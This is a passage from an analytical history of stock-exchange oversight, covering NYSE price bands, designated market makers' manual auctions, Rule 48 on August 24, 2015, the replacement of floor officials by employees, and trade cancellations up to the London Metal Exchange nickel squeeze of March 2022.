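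The single-stock circuit breaker reacted only after the price had moved. By October 2010 it had halted trading in about a dozen stocks, and Berman reported general agreement that price bands would be better. The bands move with the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and for most large companies they lie 5 percent above and below it. A sale of Accenture at one cent would be far outside them, so no exchange could execute it. If buyers return within 15 seconds, trading does not have to stop.

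The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide circuit breakers permanent in 2022. These breakers stopped all American stock trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

These rules corrected the main weakness of the LRP, but mostly by taking the decision away from people. A computer compares prices with a limit, and every venue must follow the result. It's hard to see how a DMM could have been given the same power, because rival exchanges would have had little reason to let someone whose firm traded the stock decide when they must stop, and 15 seconds is not much time to decide. People are involved mainly after the pause, when the exchange reopens the stock with an auction.

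Some discretion remains. If one side of the market's best quote is outside the bands and trading looks abnormal, the stock's listing exchange may declare a pause even though the automatic conditions have not been met. This power is narrower than the one specialists used to have, but every venue must observe the pause.

A trading pause that applies to everyone can still come too late to prevent bad trades. In January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in some of its stocks and went straight into continuous trading. The SEC found that market-wide pauses then halted trading in 84 of these securities, but thousands of trades were still cancelled.

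The NYSE gave up LRPs reluctantly. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reported that the exchange believed they had been really beneficial, and described them as a "key selling point" to investors and listed companies. By January 2015 they applied only to rights and warrants, minor securities that the new bands didn't cover. The exchange then told the SEC that it was abolishing LRPs, along with the deliberately wide quotes that signalled a large imbalance.

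It replaced both with the trading collar, a limit on how far a single order can move the price. A customer notice from NYSE (2015) gives the example of an order to buy 1,000 shares at any price, with the upper collar at $11.01. The computer buys 600 shares at prices from $10.01 to $11.00. The next shares on offer cost $11.02, so the computer cancels the order for the remaining 400. Under the old system, a price limit like this would have brought in a person to look for more sellers.

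## Setting opening and closing prices by hand

After the New York Stock Exchange abolished its liquidity replenishment points, designated market makers (DMMs) seldom had to step into trading during the day, but they still ran the auctions that open and close each stock and reopen it after a halt. In an auction, a person could look at the orders, wait for more, and choose the price. DMMs kept this discretion longer than any other power they had inherited from specialists. It also covered a lot of trading. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Bazinas, 2024) describes the close as the largest single trading event of the American day.

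### How a DMM runs an auction

Customers can send orders for the opening auction from 6:30 a.m. From 8:00, the exchange publishes every second how many shares it can already match and how large the imbalance is, according to an NYSE fact sheet. Trading is due to start at 9:30, but customers can enter and cancel orders until the DMM opens the stock. Under *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC*, the DMM must open it as close to 9:30 as possible without being "unduly hasty", particularly when the price is far from the last one.

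The DMM sees how many shares customers want to buy and sell at each price. The public sees only a summary, which includes the size of the imbalance and the price at which it would disappear.

Suppose a stock last traded at $10.00, and at that price customers want to buy 50,000 shares and sell 30,000. A higher price would attract sellers and put off buyers, and at $10.10 the two sides would match. The DMM can set the price at $10.10 and stay out of the trade, or set it at $10.00 and sell the missing 20,000 shares from the firm's own account. At a price in between, the firm sells fewer shares. Every customer who offered to pay more than the chosen price must get their shares. So the DMM decides how far the price moves and how much of the firm's money to use to limit the move, and has a financial interest in the decision.

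If the price is likely to move a long way, the DMM publishes a pre-opening indication, the range in which it expects the stock to open. A stock that closed at $50 might have an indication of $44 to $46. Anyone who thinks that range is cheap then has time to send a buy order.

An auction can also run electronically. The exchange's system messages the DMM firm's algorithm, which replies with the number of shares the firm will buy or sell, and the auction takes place without anyone on the floor acting. The exchange allows this only if the price has not moved too far and, until 2020, only if the number of shares was not too large. Otherwise a person must run the auction.

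A person must also reopen a stock after a regulatory halt, such as one for company news, and open any stock for which the DMM has published an indication. DMMs generally publish one when a company first sells its shares to the public, so those openings are manual. If a DMM cannot run an auction at all, the exchange's own computer runs it. In 2020, according to a filing with the SEC, this happened in 1 to 3.2 percent of the securities assigned to each DMM firm.

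### August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, the floor had far more difficult openings than it could handle quickly. Fears about the Chinese economy had caused a worldwide sell-off, and stock index futures had fallen 5 percent before the market opened.

At the time, an algorithm could open a stock only if 100,000 or fewer shares would trade and the price had moved by no more than a set amount, such as $1 for a stock between $20 and $50. The SEC reports that 1,682 NYSE stocks exceeded these limits that morning, just over half of those listed. A DMM responsible for 100 typical stocks would have had about 51 to open by hand at once.

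The NYSE had opened 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 that day and 86 percent by 9:45, according to the SEC staff's research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Nasdaq opened its stocks electronically at 9:30. In *MAN vs MACHINE*, an analysis for the brokerage firm Instinet, Comerford (2015) found that every Nasdaq stock in the S&P 500 opened within a second, but only one NYSE stock did. The slowest NYSE stock in the index took about 28 minutes.

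Investors could meanwhile trade the unopened stocks on other exchanges, but the published S&P 500 index took prices only from the exchange where each stock was listed. For every stock the NYSE had not yet opened, the index used Friday's closing price. The index fell only 5.2 percent, while the holdings of SPY, the main fund tracking it, were down 8 percent at current prices. The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when the published index falls 7 percent, so it was not triggered. Slow manual openings therefore probably prevented an automatic halt.

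Exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, had even more trouble than ordinary stocks. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds. Dealers price a fund from the shares it holds, and the late openings left them without a listing-exchange price for many of those shares.

But the NYSE's own report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), calls the late openings at most a secondary factor. It cites QQQ, a fund that held only Nasdaq stocks. Those stocks all opened at 9:30, yet the fund traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. This is good evidence that funds would have been in trouble anyway, but it doesn't show how much the late openings added to the trouble for funds that held NYSE stocks.

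### What Rule 48 waived

Before 2016, a DMM who expected a large price move had to publish a "mandatory indication". For a stock priced between $10 and $100, a large move meant 10 percent or $3, whichever was smaller. A floor official had to approve the indication. The DMM then had to wait at least three minutes before opening the stock, and at least one minute after any revised indication. On August 24, 638 stocks met the conditions for a mandatory indication.

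The exchange invoked Rule 48, which let it waive the mandatory indications when the whole market was volatile. NYSE (2015) explained in a notice to traders that the indications process was manual and designed for days when one or a few of a DMM's stocks would open far from their last price. The exchange invoked the rule again on August 25 and 26 and on September 1.

Comerford disputes news reports that described Rule 48 as a way to prevent panic selling or as a cut in the information available about the auctions. Traders still received expected opening prices every 15 seconds for most stocks, as on any other day. But the exchange stopped publishing these at 9:35, as it routinely did, and 62 percent of its S&P 500 stocks had not yet opened by then. This routine cutoff, not Rule 48, left traders without expected prices for the stocks that took longest to price.

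Waiving the indications made sense, because publishing hundreds of them would have delayed the openings further. But it meant that the exchange suspended a human check on the mornings when the most stocks had large price moves, since the check was practical only when few stocks needed it.

### Whether waiting produced better prices

The argument for delay is that it gives buyers time to arrive, and on August 24 the NYSE needed them. Wilson and colleagues report that between 9:30 and 10:00 the exchange executed 6.5 times its usual July volume of market orders. The NYSE was the only exchange that guaranteed these orders a trade in the opening auction, so the DMMs had to buy whatever nobody else would. They committed 6.4 times their normal amount of money to the opening.

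Comerford's data on IBM illustrate what waiting could achieve. At 9:30 the expected price was $143.75, with 114,200 shares matched and another 142,100 for sale without a buyer. The stock opened shortly after 9:35 at $144.00, and 227,522 shares changed hands. The wait nearly doubled the number of shares traded and apparently gained sellers 25 cents a share. However, the expected price had already been $144.00 at 9:29, so the gain may have been noise.

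A good opening price should be close to where the stock trades soon afterwards, so Comerford measured how far prices moved between the opening and 10:00. On August 24, Nasdaq stocks rose by 1.01 percent on average and NYSE stocks by 1.49 percent, so the NYSE's opening prices were further from later prices. On the other three days when the exchange invoked Rule 48, NYSE stocks moved less on average than Nasdaq stocks, for example 1.14 percent against 1.56 percent on August 25, but they had opened later and had less time to move. The movements of individual NYSE stocks varied at least as much as those of Nasdaq stocks on all four days.

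Nasdaq's own economists later reached a similar conclusion. In research that Markets Media published in 2020, they compared each S&P 500 stock's opening price with its average price over five minutes. They found that the gap was smaller on Nasdaq in stressed markets. They noted that the NYSE sometimes delayed openings by well over 15 minutes, which gave DMMs time to copy prices from stocks that had already opened. Nasdaq competes with the NYSE for listings, so it had a reason to publish this result. The two exchanges also list different companies. Still, neither study found that the delays helped when prices were most volatile.

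DMMs helped by putting up money, but they did not need to delay the opening to do so, since a DMM's algorithm can also commit the firm's money. Waiting is easier to justify when a single company has surprising news, because the DMM can look for buyers while the rest of the market trades normally. When most stocks are falling, a DMM who waits for more information is partly waiting for other DMMs to open their stocks.

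### The 2016 rules

The exchange changed its opening rules in 2016. Its sister exchange, NYSE MKT, adopted the same changes and explained them in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE MKT LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2016). The changes were meant to keep the "human touch" for openings with a large change in price or volume, while opening as many stocks as possible close to 9:30. NYSE MKT also conceded that waiving all indications may have left traders short of information.

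Under the new rules, a DMM had to publish an indication if a stock was likely to open more than 5 percent from its last price. An algorithm could run the opening if the price had moved by no more than 4 percent and the volume was no more than 150,000 shares, or 500,000 for stocks with busier openings. On volatile days, the threshold for publishing an indication rose to 10 percent, the algorithm's price limit rose to 8 percent, and the volume limit no longer applied. A day counted as volatile if S&P 500 futures had moved more than 2 percent by 9:00 a.m., or if the exchange decided that wider limits were necessary.

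If these rules had applied on August 24, 2015, they would have required 278 indications instead of 638, and 573 manual openings instead of 1,682. The exchange dealt with the overload mainly by requiring a person in fewer cases. A stock due to open 6 percent lower would get a person's attention on a quiet day but not necessarily on a turbulent one. This is defensible because a 6 percent fall is less surprising when the whole market is down 5 percent. But a fixed limit is a crude way to find surprising cases, since it ignores how far each stock has moved relative to the others.

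The exchange deleted Rule 48 but gave its chief executive a similar power. The chief executive could suspend the indications, the limits on electronic openings, and the requirement that a floor official approve electronic reopenings of stocks after a market-wide halt. The chief executive had to notify the exchange's chief regulatory officer and inform the SEC's staff. An early version of the proposal said the chief executive would "consult with" the regulatory officer, but the exchange changed this to "notify" and made clear that the officer did not have to approve.

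The exchange also started publishing imbalance figures every five seconds until each stock opened. This fixed the gap Comerford had criticised and didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

### Raising the limit to 10 percent

In 2016 the exchange told the SEC that stocks with very heavy opening volume needed a manual opening, because such volume probably included large blocks of shares, and floor brokers could look for someone to take the other side. When the trading floor closed on March 23, 2020, because of COVID-19, DMMs could no longer run any auction by hand, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Their algorithms ran the auctions instead, and the exchange's computer ran those that the algorithms could not.

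The exchange relaxed the limits on electronic auctions when the floor closed. It kept the relaxed limits after DMMs began to return in June, and in July 2021 the SEC approved making most of them permanent:

| What an algorithm could run | Before March 2020 | Permanent rule from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Price moves up to 4% (8% on volatile days), with volume limits on ordinary days | Price moves up to 10%, any volume |
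| Closing | Price moves up to 2–5%, depending on the share price, and up to 100,000 shares | Price moves up to 10%, any volume |
| Reopening after a trading pause | Same as for openings | Price moves up to 5%, any volume |

A stock that closed at $50 and is about to open at $47 on an ordinary day has fallen 6 percent. Under the old rule, an algorithm could open it only between $48 and $52, so a DMM had to publish an indication and then open it by hand. Under the new rule, the algorithm can open it anywhere from $45 to $55, so no one has to look at the stock before it opens at about 9:30. No one has to publish an indication either, because the exchange also raised the threshold for indications to 10 percent.

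The NYSE had wanted 10 percent for reopenings too. The SEC asked whether a stock should be able to reopen that far away immediately after a pause without human intervention, and the exchange lowered its proposal to 5 percent. If the move is larger, a person gets involved. The other main listing exchanges also start at 5 percent, but for larger moves they extend the pause and widen the price range by another 5 percent, repeating this until the orders can trade.

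To show that the relaxed limits worked, the exchange compared February 2020, the last full month before the floor closed, with July to October, when DMMs were back in reduced numbers:

| | February 2020 | July–October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings run electronically, all stocks | 85.9% | 96% |
| Openings run electronically, S&P 500 stocks | 75.9% | 89.6% |
| Closings run electronically, all stocks | 57% | 90.9% |
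| Closings run electronically, S&P 500 stocks | 5.5% | 53.6% |
| Average opening price dislocation | 3.27 spreads | 3.22 spreads |
| Average closing price dislocation | 0.82 spreads | 0.69 spreads |

Price dislocation is the gap between the auction price and the average price in ordinary trading during the five minutes after the opening or the two minutes before the close. The exchange divided this gap by each stock's average spread, so a lower number means the auction price was closer to that average, relative to the spread.

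For a DMM with 100 typical stocks, manual openings fell from about 14 a day to 4, and manual closings fell from 43 a day to 9. The DMM therefore has more time for each difficult auction but much less practice. These are averages, and on a morning like August 24 many stocks can exceed even a wide limit at once.

The largest change was at the close in S&P 500 stocks. People had run almost all of these auctions, probably because of the old limit of 100,000 shares. Large companies often trade more than that at the close, even when the price hardly moves. After the change, DMMs still ran 46 percent of these closings by hand. Few large stocks move 10 percent between the last trade and the closing auction, so DMMs probably chose to run most of these themselves.

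The figures on dislocation are reassuring but do not prove that algorithms set better prices. Spreads were wider in the later period, and dividing by a wider spread makes the same gap look smaller. If spreads had widened by about 19 percent, the whole improvement at the close would disappear when measured in cents. The exchange also had no comparison group, unlike researchers who studied the floor's closure directly. Its figures support the conclusion that removing people from a large number of auctions caused no obvious harm on average, but they don't show whether people did better in the few auctions where the price was hardest to find.

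The exchange also ended spoken orders at the close. Floor brokers had been able to call out an order at the DMM's post by 4:00 p.m. and enter it electronically afterwards, so electronic closings had to wait until 4:02. In February 2020 these orders made up only 0.1 percent of floor brokers' orders for the close. Without them, electronic closings could take place shortly after 4:00. Brokers kept the Closing D Order, an electronic order type that only they could use. Its share of orders placed specifically for the closing auction rose from 34.5 percent in February to 38.8 percent in October.

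### Limits on the closing price

Until 2022 the exchange set no fixed range for the closing price a DMM could choose. The DMM had to fill all the better-priced orders on the larger side and keep the market fair and orderly, but could otherwise use judgement. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule* (2022) added a range. It runs from the last sale price, adjusted if necessary to lie between the exchange's best bid and offer, to the price at which customers' orders would clear without the DMM. The exchange publishes both prices before the auction.

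In the earlier example, there were more buyers than sellers, the last price was $10.00 and the clearing price was $10.10. The DMM must now close the stock between those two prices. Before the change the DMM could have closed it at $9.98 by selling enough shares. The DMM can still add the firm's shares to the auction after trading ends, but only at prices within the range.

The exchange reported that 95.6 percent of closings between January 2021 and June 2022 were already within the range. Almost three-quarters of the rest missed it by only one or two cents. Assuming that DMMs would have carried on as before, the rule changed the price by more than two cents in only about one closing in 85, so by that measure it removed little real discretion.

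The exchange's data suggest that DMMs' rare departures from the range were not valuable. In late 2021 and early 2022, closing prices within the range were 11.3 percent closer to the average price of the last two minutes than prices outside it. The gap was 40 percent on a volatile day in March 2022 when index funds adjusted their holdings. This isn't a clean test of DMMs' judgement, because they may have gone outside the range mainly in difficult auctions, where any price would have been far from the average. But the data show no sign that they used the extra freedom to rescue bad closings.

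In October 2023 the exchange also proposed to the SEC that DMMs lose some of their advantage in seeing orders. They would no longer see the total orders at each price during the trading day, except when reopening a stock after a halt. They would still see these totals before the opening and after 4:00 p.m., for use in the auctions. Under the existing rules, floor brokers could ask DMMs for this information. The exchange argued that ending DMMs' access during the day would justify lifting old restrictions on them, such as limits on their use of telephones, and make the business more attractive to new firms.

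In August 2024 the exchange began including floor brokers' Closing D Orders in its public figures from 3:50 p.m. instead of 3:55. The share of these orders arriving before 3:50 rose from under 20 percent to over 27 percent, according to Public (2024), which reposted the exchange's figures. The public could then see more closing orders earlier, which further reduced the DMM's advantage.

PolicyRisk's *NYSE Sharpens Auction Price Calculations for Fairness* describes a 2025 proposal to the SEC for new reference prices at openings and reopenings. These prices are used to determine whether a stock's price has moved far enough to require an indication. Because the percentage move is measured from the reference price, changing that price can change how often a person has to act, even if the percentage limit stays the same.

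DMMs recently regained some flexibility. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Updates Rules for Market Makers' Closing Price Calculations* (2026) reports that since March 2026 they can set the closing price of certain exchange-traded products using a calculation of the fund's end-of-day value. *NYSE Proposes Rule Change to Allow Flexible Pricing in ETP Closing Auctions* describes this as a narrow exception to the 2022 range. DMMs may leave the range only to follow the calculated value. The exception makes sense for a fund that trades rarely, because its last sale may be hours old and the value of its holdings may have changed since.

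### The failed openings of January 2023

On January 24, 2023, the NYSE began trading in 2,824 securities, including shares of 3M, Verizon and Wells Fargo, without an opening auction (Free Malaysia Today, *Manual error triggered major NYSE trading glitch*, 2023). No designated market maker had chosen an opening price for them, either by hand or through an algorithm.

In an account published by Markets Media, the exchange traced the failure to a manual error in the setup of its disaster-recovery system at the start of the day. It decided to cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 securities. In 84 securities that had entered a trading pause within the first 45 seconds, it also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant, so that they would not count towards the day's high and low prices.

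The exchange therefore cancelled trades in fewer than one in ten of the affected securities. Many stocks evidently traded at tolerable prices without an auction, though exchanges cancel only trades at clearly wrong prices, so smaller losses would not appear in this count. In the others, the missing auction led to trades at clearly wrong prices. The rules made DMMs responsible for opening these stocks, but that responsibility was useful only if the system held back ordinary trading until they had acted. That morning, a mistake by someone who had no part in setting prices let ordinary trading begin before they had acted.

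## Approval by floor officials

Designated market makers (DMMs) ran the auctions on the New York Stock Exchange, but they needed a floor official's approval for some decisions, such as publishing a pre-opening indication and, until 2015, making certain trades far from the last price. Under the rules, an official could block these decisions by refusing approval. In 2021 the exchange told the SEC that some of these approvals had become a formality, and it replaced the officials with its own employees.

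### What officials approved and why

NYSE wanted someone with no stake in a decision to judge it. Under its rules, set out in an exhibit to the 2021 filing, officials were to give "an impartial professional assessment of unusual situations" at openings and reopenings. A DMM was supposed to consult an official if a stock was going to open more than 30 minutes late or far from its last sale price, or if there was a large imbalance. Once the two agreed that customers had had a reasonable chance to take part, the DMM was to open the stock.

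The DMM remained responsible for the result. An official's approval could count in the DMM's favour, but under the rules it "will not exonerate the DMM" for a bad opening. Delaying an opening without approval counted as a sign of poor performance, so DMMs had a good reason to ask for it.

When two brokers disagreed about how many shares they had traded, the official gave most weight to what other members said. If nobody else had witnessed the trade, the smaller number usually applied. Someone on the floor was well placed to make this kind of judgement because the evidence was mostly what people nearby had heard.

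Officials also checked specialists and DMMs who traded for their own firms, a job that mattered more to customers. Under a rule the SEC described in 2006, a specialist adding to the firm's holding in an active stock needed an official's approval to buy at a price above the last sale. Without that check, a specialist could push up the price of shares the firm already owned.

In a 2008 filing with the SEC, the exchange listed 32 rules that gave floor officials supervisory or approval duties. When it replaced the officials in 2021, it had to change only 18 rules that gave them a role. The exchange had reorganised its rulebook in the meantime, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much their duties had shrunk.

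### The one- and two-dollar rule

NYSE (2021) said that officials had less to do because software now handled many of the situations that had once required them, and because their approval in other cases had become "pro forma rather than substantive". The filing's only example was a rule requiring approval for a trade $1 or $2 from the last price. The exchange had deleted that rule in 2015, by which time it applied only to certain trades by designated market makers (DMMs).

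According to a 2007 filing by the exchange with the SEC, the rule was older than the federal securities laws of the 1930s and began as a check on specialists' opening prices. In 1945 the exchange extended it to all trades priced more than $2 from the previous trade, and in 1970 to groups of related trades that together moved the price that far. It added the $1 limit for lower-priced stocks in 1979. An official who had no part in the trade had to approve it before the exchange published it. Customers could not see the waiting orders, so the official could often judge better than they could whether the price was reasonable.

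In July 2007, six months after the Hybrid Market had made automatic execution normal, the exchange stopped requiring approval for most trades. It argued that officials could not review a trade that a computer executed at once, and that the customer might miss a good price if the computer had to wait. The exchange had still been checking for violations, and many of those it found were automatic trades for which nobody could have requested approval in time. It also pointed out that rival electronic markets had no such rule.

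The exchange also dropped the requirement for trades that brokers negotiated by hand, so speed was not the only reason. For these trades it relied on the customer, a trader who could now see much the same market information as the broker and could demand compensation for an unreasonable price.

But the exchange kept the rule for trades in which a specialist alone decided the price, such as at the opening and the close. It told the SEC that an official's independent evaluation would ensure that specialists kept the market fair when there was a large imbalance. It also made this part of the rule stricter by requiring specialists to ask for approval before a trade. Previously, officials could approve a trade after it happened, as long as the exchange had not yet published it.

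Eight years later the exchange deleted what was left of the rule. It told the SEC in a 2015 filing that the rule now applied only to openings, reopenings and closings, where other protections made it unnecessary. Since 2008 the exchange had published imbalances before these auctions, so many people could see where a stock was likely to trade. Almost half of the approvals under the one- and two-dollar rule were for trades where an official was already approving a mandatory indication.

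Slightly more than half were therefore not duplicates. Suppose a stock closed at $50 and the DMM wanted to open it at $47.50 by buying shares for the firm. The one- and two-dollar rule required approval for this $2.50 move, but an indication was mandatory only for a move of $3 or more. After the deletion, the DMM could open the stock at $47.50 without anyone's approval. An opening at $46, a $4 move, would still have involved an official.

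The exchange's claim about public information is also only partly convincing. Traders who see a low opening price coming can send orders to buy, which may raise it. But they can't make the DMM wait, and they don't know how much of the firm's money the DMM is willing to use, whereas an official could ask about both.

The exchange filed the change on July 29, 2015, and such changes normally take effect after 30 days, which would have been August 28. It had justified removing this check by pointing to the mandatory indications, but Rule 48 allowed it to waive those on the days when prices moved most. It did so on September 1, so a DMM could probably open a stock far from its last price that morning without either approval.

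The exchange had a strong practical reason to remove the rule. A DMM's algorithm could not open a stock that had moved by $2 if an official had to approve the trade first, so the DMM had to open it manually, and possibly late. That is a good argument against a slow check, but it doesn't show that the check had no effect. Neither the 2007 filing nor the 2015 one gives the number of trades that officials refused, or the number of prices that changed after a DMM spoke to an official.

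### Employees replace members

The exchange started using employees as officials because it was running out of experienced members. By 2008 it had shrunk its floor from five trading rooms to two, and many senior members had retired or lost their jobs. It had hired several former members, including three who had been senior floor officials, so it changed its rules to let employees like them serve as officials. These employees needed the board's approval and had to meet the same training and examination standards as members.

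In 2021 the exchange removed members from the role altogether. The chief executive or a designee now selects employees as trading officials based on their experience. These officials do not need the yearly board appointment, course and examination that members had needed. They report to the head of equities, who runs the trading business, and have no regulatory role. The exchange expected its existing employee officials to continue under the new title, so the main change was that working brokers and DMMs could no longer serve.

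The exchange also redistributed some of the officials' powers:

| Decision | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an indication before an opening | A senior floor official approves | A trading official approves |
| Suspending certain closing rules for one stock | A senior floor official approves, and an exchange officer also supervises | A trading official supervises and approves |
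| Settling a dispute over $10,000 or more | Three floor officials, if both sides agree, or arbitration | Arbitration |
| Moving a stock to another DMM in an emergency | The chief regulatory officer and two senior floor officials decide by majority | The chief regulatory officer decides |
| Compensating firms for system failures | Three senior floor officials and three employees decide | The exchange decides |

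Some of these powers were clearly more than a formality. In an emergency, two senior floor officials could outvote the chief regulatory officer on whether to take a stock away from a DMM. The exchange argued that such decisions were mainly regulatory and that regulatory staff should make them. That may well be a good reason to transfer a real power, but it is unrelated to whether officials were still using their judgement.

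In March 2021 the SEC asked whether members would lose fair representation, whether employees would face new conflicts of interest and should have mandatory training, and whether members knew things that employees did not. The only comment it received was the exchange's own reply. The SEC approved the change on June 16, 2021.

The exchange's best argument concerned conflicts of interest. As the SEC summarised it, employees would not belong to a firm that competed with others on the floor. A floor official who was also a broker might have to rule on a competitor one day and ask a DMM for help the next. Barring officials from ruling on trades they were directly involved in could not remove that conflict, because they would still be judging people they worked with.

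But employees have a different conflict of interest. The exchange earns money from trading and competes for it with other exchanges, and a trading official reports to the person in charge of that business. An official who often delayed openings might be protecting investors while making the exchange look slow. The SEC accepted the reporting line because the officials' main job was to supervise trading. It also thought taking them out of large disputes would help, but most of their remaining work involves DMMs, whom the exchange needs.

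The obvious alternative was to use regulatory staff. The exchange had barred them from serving as floor officials in 2008, partly because they ran the training and examination for the job, but that reason no longer applied once the exchange abolished the examination. It had also chosen regulatory staff for a similar task a year earlier. In April 2020 the SEC approved a new post, the regulatory trading official, to review whether a floor broker had called out an order in time for the closing auction. The auction had to wait for the review, and the official had to record it by the next business day. These requirements made the review harder to skip, although the DMM still made the final decision. In November 2020 the exchange proposed to abolish the post because it was ending spoken orders at the close.

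The exchange agreed that members might have relevant knowledge, and replied that it had hired former members for that reason. This works as long as there are enough former members to hire. On training, the exchange said that it already kept these employees up to date on rules and technology. An examination gives outsiders some evidence of competence, though it doesn't guarantee good judgement. The exchange did not replace the examination with anything outsiders could check.

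### A formality, or a decision made earlier

This history can be read as the gradual weakening of a human check. Officials had less time and fewer unusual cases, and the information that had made them useful became public. Eventually, according to the exchange, they approved whatever the DMM proposed. The claim is somewhat credible, since an exchange gains little by telling its regulator that its supervisors were adding nothing. But the exchange was also asking for permission to replace them, and its one example doesn't support the claim well. In 2015 it had called the one- and two-dollar approvals duplicative and impractical, which is different from saying that officials always agreed. The exchange also gave most of the remaining approvals to new officials instead of abolishing them, which is odd if they were all formalities.

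The other reading is that people still make the judgement, but earlier. An official used to decide whether each trade was too far from the last price. Now the exchange and the SEC set a limit in advance, and software applies it to every order. Setting the limit can be a real exercise of authority. For example, the exchange lowered its proposed limit for electronic reopenings from 10 to 5 percent while the SEC (2021) was reviewing it, and the change applied to every stock.

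Rule-writing gets uneven scrutiny, however. The 2007 and 2015 changes to the one- and two-dollar rule took effect without an SEC approval order, though the SEC had 60 days to step in. In 2007 it also waived the usual 30-day wait. A limit in software also can't take account of something unforeseen, such as a rumour about one company or a DMM who seems short of money, which an official at the post might have noticed.

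Better records could show which reading is right. Comparing the price a DMM first suggested with the price after the conversation would be more useful than counting refusals, which would miss the prices that DMMs never dared to propose. If officials rarely changed the price even in the 1990s, the check was always weak. If they often changed it until software limits arrived, and those limits now stop the same trades, the judgement moved from the officials to the software limits.

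The 2015 deletion also makes it possible to test whether the officials' approval was useful. In stocks priced between $30 and $100, openings that moved the price by $2 to $3 no longer required approval, while those that moved it further normally still did. If prices in the first group became more likely to reverse soon after the opening, relative to the second, approval had been useful.

On the existing evidence, the second reading fits ordinary trading during the day, where price bands and trading collars now block the extreme trades that officials were there to prevent. It fits the 2015 change less well, because no new limit replaced the official's approval when a DMM opened a $50 stock at $47.50 by hand, so one person could make a decision that had required two. In both cases the floor officials lost authority, since exchange managers and regulators write the limits.

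Trading officials still exist, and the exchange recently gave them a new task in crosses, in which a floor broker who holds matching orders to buy and sell a stock trades them with each other. Brokers used to announce a cross aloud at the DMM's post. Under the new rule, they announce it electronically to the whole floor in front of a trading official, which also prevents the DMM from learning about the trade early. The exchange proposed the change to the SEC in January 2026, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2026) approved it in March.

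Software checks that the price of the cross is no worse than the best quotes on other exchanges, and gives the broker 20 seconds to complete the cross. During that time, other brokers can take a portion of the trade, which may cancel the cross. The trading official records the announcement and acknowledges the trade, but the exchange did not describe this as approval.

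## Suspending a market and cancelling trades

Floor officials on the New York Stock Exchange approved or refused decisions before they took effect. Exchanges also have a stronger power: they can suspend trading completely or cancel completed trades. A suspension only prevents new trades, but a cancellation takes a profit from one trader to spare another a loss, so it is much more likely to end in court. The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals futures, was taken to court after it cancelled $13.4 billion of nickel trades in March 2022. Its night staff had earlier switched off an automatic safeguard.

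### Choosing a cutoff after the event

American exchanges chose their 60 percent cutoff for cancelling trades only after the crash of May 6, 2010, so nobody trading that afternoon knew which trades would stand. The exchanges measured price changes from 2:40 p.m. If a stock was at $40 then, an investor who sold at $16 got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.50 lost $23.50 a share. CFTC and SEC staff found that about 14 percent of securities fell 10 percent or more from their 2:40 price. Most of these never fell far enough for the exchanges to cancel any trades.

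One argument for cancelling few trades is that people who buy during a crash help to stop it, and they will be less willing to buy next time if an exchange may take the shares back. A buyer who has already resold the shares is worse off, because cancelling only the purchase leaves that buyer owing shares. But traders can plan for these risks only if they know the cutoff in advance. The staff recommended that procedures for cancelling trades give investors "greater consistency, transparency and predictability".

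In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. If an event affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from a reference price. For five to 20 stocks, the threshold was 10 percent. Stocks halted by the new single-stock circuit breakers had thresholds of 3 to 10 percent, depending on the share price. Exchange officials still had to apply these rules, but they could no longer choose a cutoff when they knew who would gain from it. CME already had a preset "no bust" range for its futures, the same range that set off its automatic pause.

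### Who could stop the nickel market

The LME's main nickel contract is an agreement to deliver the metal in three months. About 95 percent of its trading was electronic, which ran from 1 a.m. to 7 p.m. London time. The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets.

A trading operations team of about 20 people in London watched the market live. From 1:00 to 7:30 a.m., a team in Hong Kong took over, usually with two people and sometimes with one. Staff who saw a situation that might require a halt had to tell a manager immediately. Only senior managers could decide that the market was disorderly and suspend it. The chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, could also cancel trades. A Special Committee of non-executives with market expertise could intervene too, for example by limiting prices.

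*Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), the Court of Appeal's judgment on the cancelled trades, sets out the legal grounds. British rules derived from European Union law require an exchange to be able to halt trading when prices move significantly in a short period and to cancel trades in exceptional cases. The rules do not define a disorderly market. Chamberlain's test was whether the futures price had become disconnected from the value of physical nickel in a way that economic or political news could not explain. This test left far more to one person's judgement than the American thresholds did.

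The LME also had automatic price bands, which rejected orders priced too far from a reference price. The dynamic band limited the jump from one trade to the next, and its widest setting for nickel was $470. The static band limited larger movements over a longer period and was five times as wide, at $2,350. The operations team could widen or suspend the bands, but for technical reasons it could not suspend the dynamic band without suspending the static one.

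### Warnings on March 7

On Monday, March 7, 2022, nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Later investigation found that the main cause was a short squeeze, though traders also feared that sanctions on Russia, which had recently invaded Ukraine, would cut the supply. Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. When firms with short positions buy contracts to limit their losses, they push the price up further. Tsingshan and the other firms held most of their short positions in private contracts that the LME could not see.

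The rise also strained the LME's members, who had to deposit cash, called margin, with its clearing house to cover possible losses. The clearing house guarantees every trade, so it needs enough cash to cope if a member can't pay. It called for more than $7 billion that day, and several members paid late.

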